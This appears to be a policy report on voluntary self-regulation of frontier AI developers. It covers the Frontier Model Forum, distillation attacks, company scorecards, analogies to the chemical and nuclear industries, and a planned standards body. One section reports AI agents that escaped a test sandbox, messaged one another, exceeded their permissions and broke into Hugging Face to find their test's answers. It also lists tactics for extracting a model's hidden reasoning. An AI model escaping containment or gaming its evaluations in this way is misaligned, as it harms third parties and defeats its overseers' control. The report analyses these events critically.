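The best-documented use of the channel, which journalists made public, is against companies that copy models. Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Adversarial distillation, however, usually breaches the developer's terms of use.

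A copier opens accounts with the developer, sends the developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, because the copier's model can then learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, so copiers try to extract it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) describes several ways to do this, such as asking the model to correct a draft chain of reasoning or to grade an answer and explain the grade.

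Copying is hard to spot because honest users make the same requests. According to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages roughly 670 interactions per account, which would not look strange for a busy customer. The pattern shows only across many accounts, and it is even harder for any one developer to notice when a copier divides its requests among several. Developers therefore have a reason to share what they find.

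Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were working together through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that violates their terms of service.

The safety concern is that the copy lacks the original model's safeguards. If the copier releases it openly, anyone can use its hacking skills. The FMF also argues that copied scientific reasoning could be useful in weapons-related fields.

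But the companies decide which distillation is acceptable largely on commercial grounds. Toner notes that academics routinely distil leading models, and that companies mostly accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. Academics, too, could release a copy without safeguards. Toner also says it is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and thinks it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. A Chinese model developed without distillation would be just as dangerous if it had the same abilities and no safeguards.

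The sharing therefore serves both safety and commercial interests, and the balance depends on what the copier wants. Warning other developers that somebody is extracting hacking skills serves safety, but if the copier wants a better maths tutor, the warning mostly protects sales. The agreement permits only safety and security uses, but the FMF has not said whether members treat these two cases differently.

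Toner supports sharing intelligence about distillation, partly because the same work helps companies detect other misuse. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* goes further, arguing that the industry's own defences are necessary but not enough and that the government should step in. Toner also warns that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse for not telling governments and the public about risks.

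### Sharing, reporting and responding

The FMF's brief of May 2026 distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is the formal notice to an authority after an incident, and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering. The affected developer leads it, sometimes with outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies.

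The FMF runs only the first of these. At a NIST workshop two days after the brief came out, it said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

It wants to keep warnings between companies separate from reports to regulators because companies will share less if warning their peers can trigger a duty to tell a regulator. It also argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, since a company may not yet know what caused the incident. Both concerns are reasonable. A regulator could address the second by accepting a brief early notice and a fuller report later.

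The FMF's treatment of near-misses is more debatable. It thinks voluntary channels suit them better than mandatory reports, which could overwhelm officials with false alarms. Under the current agreement, though, a report of a near-miss at one developer would go to five competitors and no public body. The FMF cites aviation as a model, but American pilots can report near-misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, a government agency, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The FMF could do something similar without exposing the companies that send warnings.

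### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

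The table shows who learned what and when. It draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report. Details of the public disclosures come from OpenAI's announcement and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
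| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw its agents had exploited in Artifactory | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was | The public; Hugging Face had also told law enforcement |
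| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named itself | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public |

OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have warned anyone through any channel during that time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next.

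The weeks before the intrusion are a better test of the FMF's system. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents getting onto the internet. The agreement covers offensive hacking and autonomy, and the FMF had just recommended voluntary sharing of early warning signs like these. Other members could have used a warning to check what their own agents were doing with similar software. The problem extended beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic's models were also involved in hacking incidents in 2026.

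There is no public evidence that OpenAI sent the other members a warning in May or June. A likely reason, according to its technical report, is that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A sharing agreement can help only after someone inside the company recognises a warning, as the invented tester at Amazon did.

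OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw it found in early July, as companies normally do when they find a weakness in someone else's software. The agents got out a few days later through a different flaw. It is unclear whether the FMF agreement covers either flaw, because both were in ordinary software and not in a frontier model. Any developer that kept its agents behind the same program would still have wanted to know about the flaws.

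A warning through the FMF would not have reached Hugging Face either, because it is not a member. Microsoft or Google might have wanted to alert it, but the FMF has not published its rules on passing warnings to outsiders.

### Whether the Forum played a part

No public record shows that the Frontier Model Forum took part in disclosing the intrusion or responding to it. As of 10 September 2026, its list of publications included nothing on the subject. The Forum's latest news item was from February, and its only brief since the intrusion was about AI agents and biological tools. Its later framework for rating jailbreaks deals with a different problem from agents that break out during a test.

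In its announcement and July updates, OpenAI (2026) named Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. It did not mention the FMF or any government agency it had informed. METR and Redwood published a long independent review on 26 August, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the decisions made in May and June, when a warning to other companies would have been most useful.

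This doesn't prove that the FMF did nothing, because its channel is confidential and OpenAI may have used it to send the other members a detailed account on 21 July or earlier. If so, the FMF could confirm this without revealing anything about the flaws, and it would have a much better example of its system working than any in the February update.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a separate case in which an unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the model. It is also unclear whether other FMF members heard early about this case or about the June break-in at the Australian government portal, because the FMF has not said. Under the agreement, OpenAI's five competitors could have learned of the Australian break-in months before the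 government did.

### How cybersecurity centres share warnings

Meserole presents the FMF's channel as a complement to the information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, that many industries use to defend against hackers. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies each have one. When a bank notices a new kind of attack, it sends the details to its centre. Analysts there check the details and pass the warning to other members, and they can remove the bank's name first. Many centres use colour-coded labels to tell recipients how widely they may share a warning, which can range from only named individuals to the general public. Related bodies, called information sharing and analysis organisations, do similar work for groups that don't belong to a single industry.

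The FMF has far fewer members than the banking centre, which has thousands. A small group can build trust more easily, but anonymity gives its members little protection. If a warning describes an unusual model, the other five companies can probably guess whose it is.

AI companies also have different incentives from banks. A bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, whereas a developer that reports its own agent breaking into another company is admitting fault and may be giving evidence to someone who will sue it. FMF members are therefore likely to share more about attackers and copiers than about their own models' misbehaviour. The only known use of the sharing arrangement, reportedly against distillation, fits that expectation but is weak evidence for it.

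### What governments and the public do not see

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the mandate for sharing covers industry, civil society and government, but only the six member companies have signed the agreement. In May 2026 the FMF was still working to "explore" sharing with governments.

Many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the American government, including CAISI, but each company chooses what to pass on. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that companies share information about AI's progress, or don't, on the timeline and in the format they find most convenient.

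Outsiders find it especially hard to learn about models that a company uses only internally. The prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model. Three months before the intrusion, Toner had called for developers to disclose more about how they use AI internally, what their tests show and why they consider their precautions sufficient. She noted that this information overlaps very little with the trade secrets companies need to protect.

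Toner distinguishes between telling the public, telling the government and telling an independent auditor. The FMF could do all three without helping attackers. It could publish yearly totals, send CAISI the warnings that bear on national security, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality check whether members act on the warnings they receive.

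## Whether membership changes what companies do

Access Now left the Partnership on AI (PAI), saying that PAI had not changed its member companies' attitudes. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says that its information sharing has led to concrete safety improvements. Settling either claim would require showing whether members act differently than they would have outside the body, which a list of their good practices cannot do.

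### What would count as an effect

Nobody can watch the same company both inside and outside the FMF, so researchers need a substitute. The obvious one is to compare members with non-members, but members might do better for other reasons:

- Careful companies may be likelier to join, and would have been just as careful on their own.
- A government may have asked for the same practices, or a law may have required them.
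- Journalists, employees and customers may have been watching, so companies acted to protect their reputations.

All these doubts apply even to PAI's strongest example, Google DeepMind's adoption of PAI's advice on hiring data workers. DeepMind may have meant to treat the workers better anyway, or it may have feared a new law or bad press.

Following companies over time would give a better answer. Amazon and Meta joined the FMF in May 2024, and xAI did not. All three signed the Seoul commitments that month, so if Amazon and Meta had then improved much faster than xAI, the commitments alone could not explain the difference. But three companies are a very small sample, and the main studies of AI companies do not include this comparison.

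### Frameworks inside and outside the Forum

By June 2025 every FMF member had published a frontier AI framework, but this does not show that membership led them to do so. The FMF's admission criteria require a company to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing severe risks, so members would be more likely than other companies to have a framework even if the FMF had never influenced anyone.

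The FMF also could not have done much to shape the first framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that framework to 19 September 2023, before the FMF had any staff.

The Seoul commitments then asked 16 companies, six of them now FMF members, to publish a framework. According to METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four of the ten non-members (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) had published nothing by December 2025. The tracker also shows that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR does not list the other four, Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI, as missing a framework.

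All six FMF members did what the governments asked, compared with four of the ten non-members, or five if Samsung is counted. The difference is large, but several of the non-members were not building models near the frontier, so they had less reason to write a policy on catastrophic risks.

The law has since made this comparison less useful. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, whether or not they belong to the FMF. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Four of the five are FMF members, but all had the same legal reason to act. Any effect of the FMF would now have to appear in the content of the frameworks.

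### Scores against the White House commitments

The most detailed comparison covers companies' 2023 promises to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using evidence up to the end of that year. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all the items and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

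The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The six FMF members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Part of this gap is circular, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for FMF membership. But dropping that indicator changes the averages only slightly, to 73.6% and 41.7%. The table breaks down the full scores by commitment, using averages calculated from the companies' individual results.

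| Commitment | FMF members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 10% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 100% | 88% |

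If the FMF had caused the gap between members and non-members, the gap should be widest on the FMF's own subjects. It is fairly wide on two of them, red teaming and information sharing, but it is widest on rewards for outsiders who find flaws, which are not a main part of the FMF's work. The scores for protecting weights are also unreliable, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks in one place and zero in another. If the zero is correct, the non-members' average is also zero.

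A simpler explanation is that the commitments suit the FMF's members better. The White House wrote them with the makers of powerful general-purpose models in mind, and the FMF admits only companies that can develop or deploy such models. Some of the other signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

Inflection looks like a better comparison. It signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023 with the six companies that now make up the FMF, under the same pressure from the White House, but it never joined the FMF and scored 36.7%. However, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which could easily explain the low score.

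The timing also counts against a large effect. At the end of 2024 the FMF had published only a few short briefs, and its members had not yet signed their information-sharing agreement. The four founders did score higher than Amazon and Meta, which each scored 66.7% after seven months as members. Longer membership may have helped the founders, or they may have cared more about these subjects from the start.

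The scores reflect less well on PAI. Apple and IBM, two of its earliest corporate members, scored 13.3% and 53.3%. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the evidence cutoff, but it had belonged to PAI since 2017.

All these scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it for security reasons. The White House asked companies to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments require regular public reports, including on what a company changed because of its promise. Such reports would also help answer the causal question, if companies answered honestly.

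### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | FMF member | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
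| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

Members again rank highest, averaging 2.07 against 0.64 for non-members, though the index does not grade two members, Amazon and Microsoft. Three of the five non-members are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so those ratings are a poor guide to how an American company would behave outside the FMF.

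xAI is the closest match, and its history weakens the case for an effect of membership. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, it ranked fourth and Meta sixth, although Meta had belonged to the FMF for a year and a half. By July the two had moved to seventh and fourth. Neither company's membership had changed, so something else probably moved them. The index credits Meta with a more detailed framework, which it published as legal deadlines approached.

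The experts also chose their own weights. Some indicators reward companies for being open with the index, for example by answering its survey, which all four members and Z.ai did. Another indicator covers support for an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has more to do with a company's opinions than with how it tests its models.

The trend among members is more informative than their rank. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement. The FMF may have kept its members from retreating further, but it clearly did not hold them to these pledges.

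### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In its original policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

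Anthropic (2026) said that version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now includes risk reports with external review and a plan for future safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would decide case by case whether its own arguments for a release were good enough. He still preferred an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would later break quietly. By 8 July the company had revised the document four more times.

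No joint body had a formal means to respond, since PAI does not audit its partners and the FMF has no published procedure for checking or expelling members. Anthropic arguably still met the admission criteria, because it had a published safety policy and could choose to delay a model. The other members could have objected in private, but three of them had weakened their own pledges.

Companies can jointly make promises that would be hard for one to keep alone, and the leading developers say they are open to this. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each would act only if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies did not define what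 would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The FMF brings those three companies together, but it has no Chinese members and does not set binding terms. An agreement among competitors to pause might also break antitrust law unless a government approved it. The FMF had never taken on the job of holding members to their promises, so Anthropic's change does not show that it did its job badly.

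### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have much better data on Responsible Care, an older voluntary programme in the chemical industry. The main American trade association launched it in 1989, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. All the association's members had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no members for failing to comply.

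King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them separate how well a firm managed its plants from the effects of its size and products.

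Larger and better-known firms were more likely to take part, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. The finding about polluters means that a study of AI companies cannot assume that careful firms join. A firm with a poor record may gain more from the group's good name. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad firms look alike.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it made members improve faster.

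Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to take part without otherwise affecting a plant's pollution, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme began. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. This was a large increase, given that pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year.

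The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. Over the same years, participation prevented an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method used. Perhaps companies took accidents more seriously because an explosion costs the plant's owner money and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If AI companies behave similarly, a joint body may help them most with failures that would damage their reputations anyway.

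Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Certification may have little effect if it confirms that a company has the right procedures but those procedures do not require lower emissions.

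### Why the nuclear operators did better

The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits it with a large part in transforming safety at the country's plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

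INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect plants. It also holds a closed annual meeting where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* says that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems.

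Some members resisted INPO at first. After its first five years, a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, an American think tank. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
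|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members assess themselves | INPO's inspection teams | Nobody, once a company has joined |
| What a poor performer faces | Offers of help and pressure from peers | A low ranking, higher insurance costs and pressure to shut down | No stated penalty |
| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited by regulation | A race to release better models |
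| Government backing | No regulator enforces the codes | The NRC can inspect and close plants | No regulator enforces the guidance |

INPO keeps its reports confidential and its board consists entirely of industry executives, two features that critics dislike in the FMF. A joint body can apparently work despite both if it inspects its members and those that do badly face consequences. The FMF could copy the yearly ranking without any new law, and with only six members it would not need a large staff. It could not reproduce the weak competition between the operators or the power of the NRC.

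The evidence for INPO is weaker than its reputation suggests, however. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with outsiders as King and Lenox did. The operators were also under pressure from regulators, insurers and a frightened public, though some people doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the American watchdog group POGO, takes its title from the 1987 complaint of an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to the industry. World Nuclear News is an industry publication, and its article relies on INPO's chief executive. INPO very probably improved safety, but the size of its contribution is uncertain.

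The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's summary of his research, lists three features that effective programmes share. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation discipline the members, an impartial party checks their compliance, and members have a forum for negotiating new rules. The FMF itself provides only the forum.

### Common terms and faster laws

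Defenders of these bodies can reply that comparing members with non-members misses the bodies' main achievement. If the FMF publishes good advice and every company follows it, members and non-members will look the same even though the FMF has changed them all. The chemical industry offers some support for this. Pollution fell faster across the industry after Responsible Care began, and most of the improvement came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

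The FMF's work does reach people outside it. xAI appears to have used the Virology Capabilities Test, which the FMF's research fund supported, and METR's tracker points readers to an FMF brief on the parts of a framework. Neither example shows that a company became more careful as a result.

GovAI reports that safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators could require companies to do what several already did, which is easier than inventing a duty and may well have sped up the laws. But the first frameworks and the Seoul commitments both came before the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on frameworks, so individual companies' voluntary policies deserve more of the credit for these laws than the Forum does.

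The shared terms also vary in meaning more than they appear to, as the members' six versions of the biosafety threshold show. A law that uses these terms can require a company to have a threshold but still let the company decide where to set it. The 2026 index criticises frameworks for this, saying that they sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

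## The planned self-regulatory standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which does not inspect or punish its members. They are planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could go further.

Press reports do not explain why the three companies would not strengthen the FMF instead, but some obstacles are obvious. The FMF's annual revenue of $3 million would pay for little testing of frontier models. Meta has a seat on the FMF's board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects joint safety standards. Members might also send the FMF fewer warnings if it could use those warnings against them.

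### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

The plan began with a proposal for an American standards body, which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He had worked on it for months, and told the Los Angeles Times that he released it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot" (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed the wide release of their latest models under pressure from the Trump administration, and Google was discussing its own models with officials. Hassabis thought such ad hoc arrangements could not last. He also had a commercial reason to think so, because a company can plan a launch much more easily around a fixed test than around private talks with a government.

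Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a body that would work like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily hands over a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release.
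3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake. It can also check whether an AI agent deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, the government makes them compulsory, and a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
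5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix critical weaknesses.

The industry would pay most of the body's costs. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the federal government would oversee the body. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis anticipated that companies, which would at first help to design the tests, could train their models to do well on them, so he wanted the body to build up enough expertise to write its own secret tests. He left other questions open, including what score counts as a pass and who decides that a slowdown is necessary. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer could hand over its model three days before launch and still comply. A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only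 internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Rivals praised the proposal within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Fortune (2026) counted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among the supporters. Microsoft is not one of the three companies planning SAFA, which is slightly surprising given their support.

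Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's idea of a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that would have the power from the start to block a model's release. Under Hassabis's plan, a company could at first ignore the body. Hassabis had consulted Amodei before publishing and considered their ideas compatible. They agreed that the United States should lead and that only the most powerful models needed this scrutiny.

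### How the government dropped out

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

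According to 李, the White House's draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new oversight. That left the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

They had already started talking when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. The essay calls for slower AI development to give safety work time to catch up with what the models can do. Amodei still wanted laws but thought they would take too long, and said that in the meantime companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also wanted each company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed the standards. Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day and linked it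 to his own proposal.

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the planned body had grown out of Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without the government.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA has four reported functions, according to 李:

- to support outside testing of models before release;
- to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
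- to spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- to set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third could matter most. A company's safety framework may promise "adequate" safeguards without defining the word, which makes a broken promise hard to prove. If SAFA defined it, outsiders could at least judge whether a company had met the definition. The fourth would help because almost anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor.

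In late September, the working group still disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests that CAISI, the US government's institute, already runs. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

Candidates for the leading posts came from both political parties and included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat, but nobody had yet contacted some of the others. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the research group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Christiano kept his board seat, he would be helping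 to set standards for OpenAI, which the foundation controls.

Membership was also open. The working group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a level of capability that SAFA itself would set. The table compares what Hassabis proposed with what the companies were planning two months later.

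| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight, with federal agencies helping to test | None |
| Testing before release | The body runs the tests | Support for outside testers; its own tests undecided |
| Can a developer refuse? | At first, but later a model must pass to reach the US market | Not settled |
| Voice for open-source developers | Seats on the board | Not reported |
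| Slowing development | The body may coordinate it | Not among the reported functions |

### How FINRA works

Both versions are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses the people who work for them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members fund it through fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law gives it powers that no trade association has.

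A brokerage firm that deals with the public must, with few exceptions, belong to FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The SEC invites public comment and can reject the change, although minor changes take effect immediately. FINRA's examiners inspect firms regularly, and visit risky ones more often. They can demand documents and testimony, and refusing is an offence. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can ban individuals from working in the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

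Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because a firm outside it generally cannot do business with the public. A developer that SAFA expelled, however, could keep selling its models. Expulsion could still hurt the developer if large customers, insurers or government buyers chose to require SAFA membership.

The SEC's supervision also protects the firms. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold that power alone. If Congress ever made SAFA membership compulsory, it would very likely have to give a government agency final authority over SAFA's decisions.

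FINRA also has roughly 3,000 member firms, so the direct rivals of a firm in trouble make up a tiny part of the membership. If SAFA starts with three members, the other two will compete directly with any company it investigates. And FINRA mostly polices how firms treat their customers. It does not usually test a financial product before anyone can sell it, which is what Hassabis wants for AI models. In that respect his plan is closer to Amodei's aviation agency than to FINRA.

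### One failed test under three sets of rules

Suppose a company is ten days from launching a new model. Outside testers find that they can reliably bypass its safeguards and get step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. The company has committed in its own framework not to release a model in this state. Its engineers need two months to fix the problem, and a competitor is launching next week.

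Under a FINRA-style system, a government agency would already have approved a rule barring members from releasing a model that fails this test. The company would have to belong to the body to sell its model at all. It could dispute the result, but it could not release the model during the dispute. If it launched anyway, investigators could demand its test records and emails, and a hearing panel could fine it or suspend its right to sell. The competitor would have to pass the same test, so the company would lose less by waiting.

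Under SAFA as reported, the test would probably be better than it is today, because SAFA would consider the testers qualified and a SAFA standard might define what the company's promise required. The company would then know that it was about to break its promise, and SAFA would know too if the auditors had to report to it. What would happen next is unclear because, as Stan notes, nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA might announce the breach or withdraw some form of approval. It might also do nothing, since a failed test before launch is not obviously an "incident" that a company would have to report.

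The FMF would leave the launch decision to the company. The company could warn the other five members through the FMF's channel, and they could check whether the same trick worked on their own models. The FMF's guidance would recommend further assessment or stronger safeguards. Launching on schedule would break no FMF rule, and the public might never hear about the test.

SAFA would therefore add most to the FMF at the measurement stage. Its plans do not yet include anything that would clearly change a company's choice between keeping its promise and meeting its launch date.

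### Competition law

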